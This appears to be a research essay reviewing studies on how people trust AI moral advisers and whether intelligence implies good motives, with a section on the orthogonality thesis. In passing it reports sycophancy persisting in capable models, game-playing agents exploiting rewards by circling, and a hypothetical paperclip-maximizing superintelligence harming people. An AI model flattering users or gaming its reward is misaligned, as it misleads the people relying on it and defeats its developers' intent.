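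Participants first said what they thought should be done, then read an adviser's recommendation. A utilitarian adviser recommended the sacrifice because it would serve "the greater good". A non-utilitarian adviser rejected it, saying that killing people is wrong even when it has good consequences. Half of the participants read that their advisers were human and half that they were AI systems, but both groups read the same recommendations.

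The introductions were less evenly matched, presenting the humans as experts with extensive training and the AI systems as products of the latest advances in machine learning. A friend giving the same advice might not have had the same advantage over the AI.

Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, were less willing to rely on them for other issues, and would blame a person more for following an AI's advice. The differences in trust were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations across the first two studies, and participants still tended to rate the AI advisers above the midpoint of the seven-point trust scale.

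Myers and Everett also asked whether participants expected to agree with the adviser about a different moral problem. Those who had agreed with a human adviser tended to expect to agree again. Those who had agreed with an AI were less likely to expect this, and the result was the same in the second study. The researchers conclude that people are more likely to treat good advice as a fluke when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a human.

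Someone might think so for at least two reasons. She might believe that AI is erratic, so one good answer is little evidence that the next will be good. Or she might believe that it follows a principle she doesn't share, which happened to give the right answer this time. For example, someone who approves of redirecting the gas could suspect that the same AI would recommend smothering the baby.

### Why people distrust those who accept a sacrifice

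People trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or artificial. Myers and Everett review earlier research in which people generally trusted someone who would push the man off the footbridge less than someone who would refuse. The difference appeared in ratings and in a trust game, where players hand money to a partner in the hope of getting some back. Several research groups have found this preference, and a study in 22 countries found that political leaders who endorsed instrumental harm during the COVID-19 pandemic also lost trust.

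One explanation is that people doubt a utilitarian's commitment to others. Someone who refuses to kill an innocent person for any gain seems less likely to sacrifice a friend when it becomes useful. Consistent with this, people distrusted a utilitarian less if he said the decision had been very difficult, perhaps because this showed that the victim mattered to him.

Another explanation is predictability. A person who never kills is easy to predict, while a utilitarian's choice depends on how many lives each option would save. In one experiment, utilitarians seemed less predictable and less moral than people who refused to kill, but the difference disappeared when the researchers made the utilitarians seem more predictable. Predictability can't be all that people want, though. In another experiment, they preferred someone who respected other people's wishes, even when this meant breaking a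 moral norm, to someone who always followed the rules, even when this caused harm.

The general finding also has exceptions. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) objected in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* that earlier researchers had used a narrow set of dilemmas and had not tested whether the result depended on details such as whether the harm was fatal.

These explanations could have different implications for a machine. People might find a utilitarian AI predictable if they think it applies the same formula every time. But people who think an AI cares about no one may find it harder to see how it could show commitment to a person.

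In the first study, participants trusted utilitarian advisers less when one person's death was the means of saving others, but more when it was a side effect. This partly reflected their own opinions, as 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect cases, compared with 42% in the others. People trust advisers who agree with them, so Myers and Everett scored each participant's agreement with the advice from −3 to 3 and adjusted statistically to compare trust among participants who agreed equally.

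After this adjustment, participants trusted non-utilitarian advisers more than utilitarian ones in both kinds of dilemma. The loss of trust from recommending a sacrifice did not reliably differ between human and AI advisers.

### A lonely mother and a guide dog

The second study, with 1,030 participants, compared instrumental harm, such as killing one person to save others, with impartial beneficence, or giving everyone's welfare equal weight. The baby and motorcyclist dilemmas again represented instrumental harm. Myers and Everett used two other dilemmas for impartial beneficence. In one, Janet can spend a week rebuilding houses for a charity or keep her mother company after an operation. In the other, Simon can give his savings to a charity that protects children abroad from malaria or help pay for a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

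The non-utilitarian adviser now appealed to special duties toward people close to us. Most participants shared that view. Only 22% favoured the impartial option, while 45% favoured the sacrifice in the other dilemmas.

Participants rated how surprising the advice was, as a measure of what they had expected. They expected more utilitarian advice from AI than from humans, and more non-utilitarian advice from humans. Surprise is an indirect measure because people report it after seeing the advice, but the result agrees with the 2022 studies in which people predicted an AI's choices.

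The dilemmas about Janet and Simon could also help show whether people who call AI cold mean that it is impartial or that it doesn't care. If people only thought AI was willing to kill, they would have no particular reason to expect it to send Janet to build houses. If they do expect that advice, they probably think AI weighs everyone's welfare equally. The difference in expectations appeared across the two kinds of dilemma taken together, with marginal evidence that it was somewhat larger for instrumental harm (p = .052). The researchers report no separate test for impartial beneficence, so the result only hints that people expect AI to be impartial as well as willing to sacrifice.

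Participants again trusted AI less than humans, and they trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of dilemma. When the analysis controlled for agreement, utilitarian advice no longer reliably reduced trust in the dilemmas about Janet and Simon. However, the published figures for that test are inconsistent, since a test statistic of 74.49 would normally give a tiny p-value, not the reported .861. In the dilemmas about instrumental harm, participants still trusted utilitarian advisers less, and the loss of trust was greater for humans than for AI (p = .019).

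People can trust an AI less than a human and still penalise it less for being utilitarian. In a hypothetical example, among participants who agree equally with the advice, a human's trust score is 5.0 for rejecting the sacrifice and 4.4 for recommending it, while an AI's scores are 4.4 and 4.2. Participants trust the AI less in both cases, but recommending the sacrifice lowers the human's score by 0.6 points and the AI's by only 0.2.

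The difference between humans and AI is not well established, because the corresponding result in the first study, which used the same baby and motorcyclist dilemmas, was not statistically significant (p = .167). But neither study found evidence that people penalize AI more than humans for giving utilitarian advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* could mislead readers on this point, because its summary states that people trust AI less than humans "particularly when AI systems base their advice on utilitarian principles". Utilitarian advice reduced trust in both, and if anything more so in humans.

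Expectations may explain why human advisers lost more trust than AI advisers. Participants trusted advisers less when the advice surprised them, especially when it was utilitarian. People are shocked when a human expert recommends smothering a baby, but they roughly expect it from an AI. Myers and Everett suggest that AI advisers could therefore be useful for raising options that a human would be reluctant to mention. However, this suggestion rests largely on one interaction that did not appear in the first study.

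### Guessing which adviser is the machine

The remaining two studies reversed the task by asking participants to guess which patterns of advice came from an AI. This also tested whether people think of AI as erratic or rigid.

In Study 3a, 189 people read three versions of the crying baby dilemma. In the original, five other people were hiding and the father would smother the baby with his hand. In the second, he would use a pillow instead, which should make no moral difference. In the third, 100 other people were hiding, which might make a moral difference. All three advisers opposed the killing in the original version. One gave the same answer in every version. Another approved of the killing only when it would save 100 people. The third, an erratic adviser, approved of it when the father used a pillow but not when it would save 100 people.

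Participants first rated how much they trusted each adviser. They then learned that at least one of the three was an AI and judged which was likely to be one. They trusted the erratic adviser least and thought it most likely to be an AI. The adviser that always refused seemed most human, and they trusted it most. Myers and Everett had predicted that people would prefer the adviser that changed its answer when 100 lives were at stake.

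This result fits poorly with the idea that people see AI as a calculator. Only one adviser changed its answer because more lives were at stake, but participants thought a different adviser was more likely to be the machine. They seem to have associated AI with missing the point. However, none of the advisers was consistently utilitarian. Most participants also thought killing the baby was wrong even to save 100 people, so the adviser that responded to the number of lives may not have seemed sensible to them.

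Study 3b dealt with both problems. It used a dilemma on which a pilot study had found opinions to be more evenly divided. A masked man has planted explosives in a small company's office and will call off the explosion if an employee, James, kills a random colleague, which would save five others. In one variant the employee is Julie, and in another about 1,000 people would be saved. The 377 participants saw four advisers.

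| Adviser | James kills one to save 5 | Julie kills one to save 5 | James kills one to save 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never utilitarian | No | No | No |
| Responds to the number | No | No | Yes |
| Erratic | No | Yes | No |

This time, 48.5% of participants picked the adviser that always recommended the sacrifice as the most likely to be an AI, about twice the 25% expected from random guessing. When picking the adviser most likely to be human, the largest share, 38.2%, chose the one that always refused.

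Participants again trusted the erratic adviser least, but this time they most often picked the consistent utilitarian as the machine. This suggests they did not simply assign the AI label to the adviser they liked least. The erratic adviser's position in Study 3a may have depended partly on which other advisers were available to choose from. It could also reflect a belief that AI makes senseless mistakes, which people set aside when one of the options is a more stereotypical machine.

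The study shows that people associate unwavering utilitarian advice with AI more than with humans, which is the comparison the three-link hypothesis depends on. It doesn't show how common they think such advice is, so the 48.5% doesn't mean that half the public expects AI to be strictly utilitarian. For example, someone might believe that 10% of AI advisers and 2% of human advisers would recommend the killing in every version. If she met an adviser who did, she could reasonably guess that it was an AI, because the answer is five times as common among machines, but she would still expect nine out of ten AI advisers to say something else.

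Myers and Everett suggest that people may be averse to machines making moral decisions because they expect machines to be consistently utilitarian, rather than inconsistent. The studies don't directly test whether this expectation causes the distrust. In the first two, participants trusted AI less than human advisers even when it gave non-utilitarian advice, and even when they agreed with it. The researchers also didn't measure how capable of feeling or thinking the advisers seemed, so the studies can't show whether a perceived lack of feeling produced either the expectation or the distrust.

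### Distrusting advice and following it

The British results appear to hold more widely. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 participants in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI. The published summary says this was particularly so for utilitarian advice. Read literally, that means the gap in trust was wider for utilitarian advice, the opposite of the British result for instrumental harm. But the University of Kent described the British studies in almost the same way, so the wording alone doesn't reliably show whether people penalise AI more than humans for such advice.

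The participants in the 12 countries also tended to move their judgments toward the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. An adviser can evidently influence people who say they don't trust it much.

*Justification optional* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people. Participants were no more likely to accept moral advice that came with reasons than advice without any, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. People may use any recommendation as a convenient way to settle a hard question. If so, its source matters less than their ratings of trust imply.

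*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice in military decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. When participants followed the robot's advice, they gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die, and none described following it blindly. One participant wrote that the robot "does not know moral correctness. He only sees the end goal." Others thought it probably had good information but doubted its moral reasoning. These doubts are close to the folk theory that AI calculates well but lacks something needed for morality. For these participants, that something was moral understanding, which a machine could lack whether or not it had feelings.

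A longer exchange may also change which adviser people prefer. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports this preference, and that neither kind of advice changed people's behaviour when they had incentives. By contrast, the advisers in the British studies offered only a couple of sentences and could not answer questions.

### GPT-4 and the newspaper ethicist

Participants in those studies also had little advice to judge, so much of their distrust may have come from what they already believed about AI. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) tested whether people view AI advice more favourably after reading a full answer. The study used 20 problems from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. GPT-4, released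 in 2023, wrote its own answers after seeing one of Appiah's as an example of style.

In a pilot study, people read advice from GPT-4 and Appiah without knowing who had written it. The participants included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, business students, and members of the public. They rated the two sets of advice as about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's answer 57% of the time.

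The main experiment randomly assigned 642 members of the public to three groups. The first group read only the problems and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4% of the problems. The second group read both answers with their sources labelled and chose the AI's answer 46.8% of the time. The third group read the same answers without labels and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time.

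Reading good advice may not have removed most of people's aversion to AI, because the groups did not all answer the same question. The first group chose an adviser, while the other two chose the answer that was more useful to the letter writer. Someone could think ChatGPT's answer is better and still want to take a painful family problem to a human being. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of wording may account for some of the 19-point rise.

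The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so comparing them gives a much clearer measure of the label's effect. Naming the sources reduced the AI's share by about 7 percentage points. The researchers describe the 46.3% who chose Appiah's unlabelled answers as showing reduced algorithm aversion, but these people didn't know which answers came from an algorithm, so aversion to algorithms can't explain their choice. They may just have preferred what Appiah wrote.

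For four of the problems, participants were *less* favourable to the AI after reading its answer. These problems, such as whether one may move beach gear that someone has left unattended, were less emotional than the rest. Appiah had given clear instructions, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it needs a separate test. It would be surprising if people expected machines to do best with unemotional questions.

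Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that Appiah, who corresponded with the researchers, thought GPT-4 succeeded because it was persuasive and had found a "cultural average". An adviser that gives the average opinion of its culture is very different from one that recommends killing whenever that would save more lives. The column's readers also had less reason to worry about the second kind, because the letters concerned matters such as infidelity and admission fees. The experiment therefore shows that people can come to value an AI's ethical advice, but not that they would accept advice to sacrifice someone.

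### Warm and formal chatbots

How an AI talks might also affect whether people accept a hard recommendation from it. Myers and Everett suggest that people may care more about competence and less about warmth in an AI adviser than in a human one. *Not warm or cold, but appropriate* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found that this depends on what is at stake. This is the Chinese experiment in which accepting harm made a chatbot seem slightly more caring. The researchers varied both the chatbot's style, which was warm or formal, and the dilemma it answered, which involved either a risk of non-fatal harm or a risk to people's lives.

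Style alone had little effect on how moral the chatbot seemed. According to PsyPost, when the stakes were low, participants tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotions such as concern and sympathy. When lives were at risk, they attributed more moral emotion and more moral agency (the ability to make deliberate choices and answer for them) to the formal chatbot, particularly when it recommended the utilitarian option.

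The formal chatbot seemed more caring when it accepted a death, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people treated a cold manner as a sign that a machine didn't care about the victims. Perhaps emojis and a cheerful tone are out of place when somebody is about to die, while a sober explanation shows that the speaker takes the death seriously. Similarly, a patient may like a surgeon's jokes before an ordinary check-up but not before a dangerous operation.

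Zhang and Zhao did not include a human adviser, so their results can't show whether people would respond to one in the same way. The participants were also mostly young, urban and well educated. The experiment does suggest that making an AI friendlier doesn't reliably make it seem less calculating.

### Human-like, likeable and intelligent

Friendliness may matter less than other qualities when people decide whether a chatbot understands morality. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 758 people in Malaysia, 94% of them aged 18 to 23. Participants imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude about personal dilemmas, including conflicts over religion, sexual consent and abortion. They then rated how human-like, alive, likeable and intelligent such chatbots seem. They also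 rated the chatbots' morality, defined as the ability to tell right from wrong and make moral judgments, and their agency, which mainly meant acting on their own intentions instead of a programmer's. This definition of agency is narrower than the capacity to think and plan.

The researchers estimated how strongly each perception was linked to each of the others, holding the rest constant. They expressed the links in standard deviations, so a value of 0.2 means that a rating one standard deviation higher on one scale goes with a rating 0.2 standard deviations higher on the other.

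Participants who saw chatbots as more autonomous also saw them as more moral (0.28). Seeming alive (0.33) and seeming human-like (0.15) were both linked to autonomy, but neither was reliably linked to morality after accounting for autonomy. The mediation analysis is consistent with people seeing intentions in a lifelike chatbot and therefore judging it more moral. However, all the ratings came from one questionnaire, and the researchers did not vary any of the chatbot's qualities, so people who already regarded ChatGPT as a good moral adviser might instead have been readier to see intentions in it.

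Liew and colleagues left perceived feeling out of their model because earlier surveys had found that people attribute very little of it to chatbots. Their Malaysian survey therefore can't show whether a perceived lack of feeling makes an adviser seem less moral. Small differences in perceived feeling could still affect moral judgments, as they seemed to in Ladak and colleagues' survey of 26 entities.

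As in the experiments on persuasion, people did not need much trust in AI to consult it. Just over half of participants used chatbots for personal advice, but fewer than one in five said they were confident or very confident in them.

Likeability and intelligence showed a different pattern from lifelikeness. Both were directly linked to perceived morality (0.21 and 0.20), but neither was reliably linked to autonomy. Participants who thought chatbots were more intelligent tended to rate their moral judgment higher without seeing them as more independent of their programmers. But they were rating an ability, and a person can believe that an intelligent chatbot knows right from wrong without believing that it cares about doing right.

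## Inferring good motives from intelligence

Many people seem to think a more intelligent machine would care more about doing right, not just know more about what is right. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) found this tendency in nine studies with about 3,900 people in the United Kingdom.

This fits poorly with the idea that people see AI as all thought and no feeling. If they did, one might expect them to see a more intelligent AI as colder, or at least no kinder.

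### Tom and OmegaAI

In the five main studies, participants read about either a man called Tom or an imaginary AI called OmegaAI. Some studies gave each participant a single description, in which experts had tested the agent and rated its intelligence as extremely high or very low. In others, participants rated an agent with very low intelligence, read that a breakthrough had suddenly made it far more intelligent, and rated it again. OmegaAI's breakthrough was an advance in machine learning, and Tom's was a pill. The first two studies also included versions in which the agent's morality varied instead. (Myers and Everett say they preregistered all nine studies, although their supplement both makes an exception of Study 1a and links to a preregistration for it.)

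Study 1a, with 695 people, used single descriptions. On a seven-point scale, participants rated OmegaAI's morality at 2.6 when it was unintelligent and 3.5 when it was intelligent. Tom's ratings were 4.3 and 4.9. In Study 1b, with 739 people, a sudden rise in intelligence lifted Tom's morality rating only from 4.0 to 4.2. It lifted OmegaAI's from 2.4 to 3.5, which was still below Tom's initial rating. In both studies, participants thought even the highly intelligent AI was less moral than the average person.

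People also inferred intelligence from morality. When OmegaAI became more moral, its intelligence rating rose by about one point, nearly the same as the effect of intelligence on morality. This looks like a halo effect, in which one good quality improves the whole impression of someone. Myers and Everett doubt that a halo explains everything, because the effects differed between Tom and OmegaAI and between the two traits. But a halo could be stronger in some cases than in others, so this argument isn't decisive. The better evidence is that the more intelligent agent sometimes seemed more dangerous, which a generally good impression would not explain.

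The size of the effect also depended on how intelligent the AI seemed at first. In one of four pilot studies, OmegaAI started out about as capable as ChatGPT, and its morality rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.5 when it became superintelligent. Participants already thought it fairly intelligent, so its intelligence rating rose by only about 1 point, compared with 3.4 in Study 1b. People who watch real chatbots improve from year to year are in a similar position, and may infer a smaller moral improvement than people who compare a very unintelligent machine with a highly intelligent one.

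### Knowing what is right and caring about it

When people call an AI "moral", they may mean that it understands moral norms and consequences (moral competence) or that it cares about acting well (moral motivation). A skilled con artist has a lot of moral competence. He knows what his victims would consider a betrayal, which helps him hide it from them.

Myers and Everett measured competence and motivation separately in their last three studies. For competence, they asked how much the agent knows about moral norms, how well it can predict good and bad outcomes, and how well it can explain why its actions were right or wrong. For motivation, they asked how concerned it is with avoiding harm, how motivated it is to help others, and how fair it is. They also told participants to judge intelligence only by the agent's ability to achieve whatever goal it was working toward, so an agent with harmful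 goals could still count as intelligent.

| Average rating (1–7) | Competence, low intelligence | Competence, high intelligence | Motivation, low intelligence | Motivation, high intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaAI, single description (Study 2a) | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Tom, single description (Study 2a) | 3.1 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| OmegaAI, before and after (Study 2b) | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
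| Tom, before and after (Study 2b) | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

Intelligence raised ratings of both competence and motivation, but it raised competence more. In Study 2a, with 353 people, the description of the agent's intelligence accounted for half of the variation in perceived competence (partial eta squared = .50) and about a sixth of the variation in perceived motivation (.16), after setting aside the effects of other factors. It affected perceived motivation even though the definition of intelligence had nothing to do with good intentions.

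In Study 2b, with 362 people, the breakthrough raised perceived competence about equally for Tom and OmegaAI but raised perceived motivation more for the AI. Perceived motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom, based on how much the change varied between participants. People may assume that even a very unintelligent man has ordinary decency but that an unintelligent machine has none. Myers and Everett suggest that people see human morality as natural and intuitive but think a machine would have to reach it through computation.

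It isn't clear that people generally make this inference more readily about machines. Studies 2a and 3 found no reliable difference between Tom and OmegaAI in the effect of intelligence on motivation. In Study 3, 365 people rated how the breakthrough had changed the agent, using a slider from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased). The average rating for moral competence was 19 for both agents, and for moral motivation it was 14 for OmegaAI and 12 for Tom. The question was about changes resulting from the breakthrough, so people apparently believe that greater intelligence improves motives, not just that the two tend to occur together.

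The motivation ratings may reflect more than whether participants thought the AI cared. The fairness question mentioned being unbiased and impartial, and a participant might expect a cleverer AI to make fewer biased mistakes without thinking that it cares about anyone. Or she might think it fair because it has nothing to gain, which doesn't mean she thinks it has kind motives. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* proposes that people are willing to let AI enforce moral rules because they think it lacks selfish motives. Myers and Everett averaged the three answers, so a higher score could partly reflect either of these beliefs.

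### More trusted, but not safer

People generally trusted a more intelligent AI more, but they saw it as more dangerous in some studies and less dangerous in others. If they thought it had better motives, they might be expected to fear it less as well as trust it more. The table gives the differences in trust and perceived danger for the eight studies that used a seven-point scale.

| Study | AI that participants compared | Change in trust | Change in danger |
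|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Future AI that never matches humans, or surpasses them | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Pilot B | OmegaAI failing at vaccine research, or excelling at it | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| Pilot C | OmegaAI at ChatGPT's level, then superintelligent | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Pilot D | OmegaAI as a basic autonomous system, then superintelligent | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Study 1a | OmegaAI with very low or extremely high intelligence | +1.6 | 0.0 |
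| Study 1b | OmegaAI with very low intelligence, then far higher | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| Study 2a | As in Study 1a, with the narrower definition | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| Study 2b | As in Study 1b, with the narrower definition | +2.0 | −0.4 |

In Study 3, participants expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy (18 on the slider) and more dangerous (13). Myers and Everett write that higher intelligence increased trust in all their studies, but Pilot C is an exception. The evidence for the two decreases in danger, in Pilot B and Study 2b, is weak.

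How dangerous the less intelligent AI seemed may explain some of this pattern. Perceived danger rose most when that AI was a chatbot like ChatGPT, a basic autonomous system, or AI that would never match humans, which all had danger ratings of about 4. The less intelligent versions in the other five studies in the table had ratings between 4.4 and 4.7, perhaps because people expect an incompetent AI to make mistakes. Extra intelligence would then remove that danger while adding another. However, this comparison is informal, and Study 3 doesn't fit it, because people expected the danger to grow even though OmegaAI started out very unintelligent.

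Myers and Everett offer a different explanation: intelligence makes an AI more capable of harm but also makes it seem better motivated, and these effects partly cancel out. In Study 3, people who expected a larger improvement in motivation also expected a larger gain in trustworthiness and a smaller increase in danger. Among people who expected the same improvement in motivation, those who expected a larger gain in moral competence tended to expect slightly less trustworthiness. They may have been imagining something like a con artist, who understands morality better than he practices it. These are correlations between people's answers, and the researchers did not vary competence and motivation separately.

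Tom's intelligence worried people more than it reassured them. In Study 1b, his breakthrough raised his danger rating from 3.3 to 4.0 and barely changed how much people trusted him. The ratings in Myers and Everett's supplement don't support the claim in their general discussion that intelligence reduced fear of humans. Myers and Everett think people find it easier to imagine a cruel man than a cruel machine. In Study 1a, participants trusted an immoral Tom less (2.2) than an immoral OmegaAI (3.1), perhaps because they assumed that Tom did wrong knowingly, whereas the AI didn't understand right and wrong.

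### The orthogonality thesis

People who look for cruelty in a machine could overlook one that does great harm without it. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. A brilliant agent could therefore want only to make as many paperclips as possible, and it might turn people into paperclips without disliking them.

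The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), therefore accepts that the thesis is false if taken literally and defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal, as long as it is not impossibly complex and does not concern their own intelligence.

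In one argument, Armstrong imagines connecting an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, to an ordinary AI whose goal is to make paperclips. Before each decision, the ordinary AI asks the oracle what every available action would lead to, then picks the one that yields the most paperclips. Together they form a superintelligent system with that goal, and the same setup would work for nearly any other. Anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis would have to explain why nobody could ever build the oracle. Armstrong also cites an online commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

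The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible, so intelligence and good goals could still be strongly linked in the machines that people actually build. Similarly, a bus of any size can be any colour, yet nearly all of London's double-deckers are red because people decided to paint them that way, not because of their size.

### Could reasoning lead to better goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for the narrow kind of intelligence that finds means to a given end. A superintelligence in the usual sense would outdo humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including about ethics. For example, a woman raised to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend her life. If humans can reconsider their goals in this way, Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence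 could not.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that an AI could reconsider its goal, but asks what standard it would use. Suppose an AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It will judge the change by how many paperclips would result, because that is still its goal, and protecting ecosystems will normally produce fewer. It might switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, but only for the sake of paperclips. Häggström suggests that humans change their goals more easily partly because they don't clearly know their final goals.

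This is a good reply if the AI has a single, well-defined final goal, but it is less clear what would happen if its goals were as muddled as a person's.

Another objection combines two views about morality. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths. Moral internalism, in its strong form, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. If both are true and a superintelligence could discover the moral truths, it seems it would have to be motivated to act on them. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward realism and 41% toward internalism. Dung adds that realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists, so fairly few may hold both views.

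Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If an AI wrote excellent ethics papers, stated that killing is wrong, and then killed everybody, an internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Internalism therefore doesn't show that an AI skilled at moral reasoning would be safe. Bostrom similarly argues that an AI could plan superbly while lacking some other ability that it would need to grasp moral truths fully.

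Both replies depend on the difference between competence and motivation. Under the orthogonality thesis, moral competence can grow with intelligence, but motivation need not. Participants in Study 2a gave the intelligent OmegaAI a much higher rating for competence, which is consistent with the thesis. They also rated its motivation higher, though by a smaller amount, and philosophers dispute that inference.

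Some critics argue that intelligence and values develop together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence is not separate from its values. That may be true, but values that serve an organism can be bad for others, as a fox's are for chickens. The philosopher Peter Railton's version, which Dung discusses, is more relevant to morality. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning about the rest of the world may depend on each other, so a highly intelligent AI would normally acquire both abilities.

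Dung answers with examples from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding some results more than others. They can train a system to pursue almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some systems that play video games have learned to circle forever because this earns points. Dung leaves open whether developers could also produce very broad abilities whatever reward they chose. If they couldn't, intelligence and goals would be less independent than the thesis implies.

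Ordinary people probably haven't worked through these arguments, and may rely on their experience of other humans. Dung recounts the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. But many of the scientists who fled Germany were in danger themselves, so their departure is poor evidence that intelligence gave them moral insight. Armstrong lists brilliant scientists of very different character, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. Even if more intelligent humans tend to be somewhat more decent, that might be because humans depend on one another, which need not be true of a machine.

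### Safety training as the hidden cause

Intelligent AI may behave well because its developers separately decided to make it do so, rather than because it is intelligent. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable language models tend to agree more closely with human moral judgments, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety work. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. They also hire testers who try to provoke bad behaviour. Myers and Everett argue that an equally capable model would not show the same agreement without this training, or if its effects were removed.

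People who infer good conduct from intelligence could therefore be roughly right about the best-known chatbots, but for the wrong reason. They would be wrong about a powerful model that a company released without safety training. Greater capability also hasn't removed every kind of bad behaviour from models that have had safety training. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) mentions that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, has persisted while models have become much more capable.

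Myers and Everett call the inference a "moral illusion" and worry that if the public believes smarter AI is automatically safer, it may stop demanding the safety work that makes the belief look true. Their experiments provide only limited support for this worry. Participants answered no questions about regulation or spending on safety, and in several studies they thought the more intelligent AI was more dangerous. People who trust a machine more but also consider it more dangerous might still want someone to oversee it.

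"Illusion" may also be too strong a word. Participants knew little about the AI except its intelligence, and it isn't irrational to guess that a cleverer system is somewhat better behaved if that was true of the systems they had heard of. Myers and Everett acknowledge that their participants need not have rejected the orthogonality thesis. They object mainly to inferring good motives, because safety training produces behaviour that people like, which they think falls short of real concern for human welfare. Some participants may have assumed that OmegaAI's developers would try to make it ethical. Myers and Everett doubt this because the text attributed the change only to a breakthrough in intelligence, but the text doesn't rule it out.

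### Better-meaning and more utilitarian

A person could think that a more intelligent AI means well and still expect it to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. Suppose an agent gives each life the weight *w* and the rule against killing the weight *r*. The push saves a net four lives, so the agent will do it if 4*w* is greater than *r*. If people think intelligence makes an AI care more about everybody, they expect a higher *w*, which makes the push more likely, but if they think it makes the AI take the rule more seriously, they expect a higher *r*, which makes it less likely.

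A higher rating for moral motivation is compatible with either belief. The questions about helping others and being impartial seem closer to *w*. The question about avoiding harm is ambiguous, because it could mean not pushing the man off the bridge or saving the five people on the track. At least some people seem to associate caring with the sacrifice, as participants in the Chinese chatbot experiment did.

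Myers and Everett have studied both expectations, but in different people. In their research on moral advisers, participants expected utilitarian advice from AI but did not rate how intelligent or well-meaning the advisers were. In the research on OmegaAI, participants rated its intelligence and motives but did not predict what it would do in a dilemma. So these studies can't show whether the people who expect good motives from an intelligent AI are the same people who expect it to sacrifice somebody.

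The participants did not rate OmegaAI's capacity to feel either. In other surveys, people have attributed almost no feeling to AI. If these participants think the same of OmegaAI, many of them believe a machine can be motivated to help people without feeling anything for them. That would weaken one version of the three-link hypothesis, in which people go from "it doesn't feel" to "it doesn't care" and from there to "it will sacrifice people". Another version could still hold, in which people expect the sacrifice because they think the machine cares about everyone equally and feels no horror that would stop it.

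## What language models choose, and how people judge it

People expect AI to accept a sacrifice more readily than a human would. Researchers can test this expectation by giving language models the same dilemmas psychologists give people. In studies from 2025 and 2026, models that answered alone did not generally behave as people expect, though their answers depended on the model and the question's wording. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the results are best read as a record of older models.

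### A preference for doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' decisions with people's. A representative sample of 285 Americans and several models answered 22 dilemmas in the first study of the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. The models gave more altruistic answers than the people did when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. When the better total outcome required breaking a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning they usually favoured doing nothing over acting.

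In the trolley problem, a model biased towards inaction seems to follow the rule against killing strictly, because following that rule also means doing nothing. But other moral rules can require action. Suppose a nurse has promised a dying man that she will phone his estranged son, and she now realises that the call would only make the whole family miserable. She has to call to keep her promise, but not calling would lead to the better outcome. A model with this bias would advise her not to call, and would then look utilitarian.

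In the second study, with 490 people, the researchers found the same bias again. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", while people did not. Answering "no" spares the single worker when the question is whether the computer should turn the train, but kills him when the question is whether it should leave the train on its track. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models also showed both biases in more realistic dilemmas, where people showed neither.

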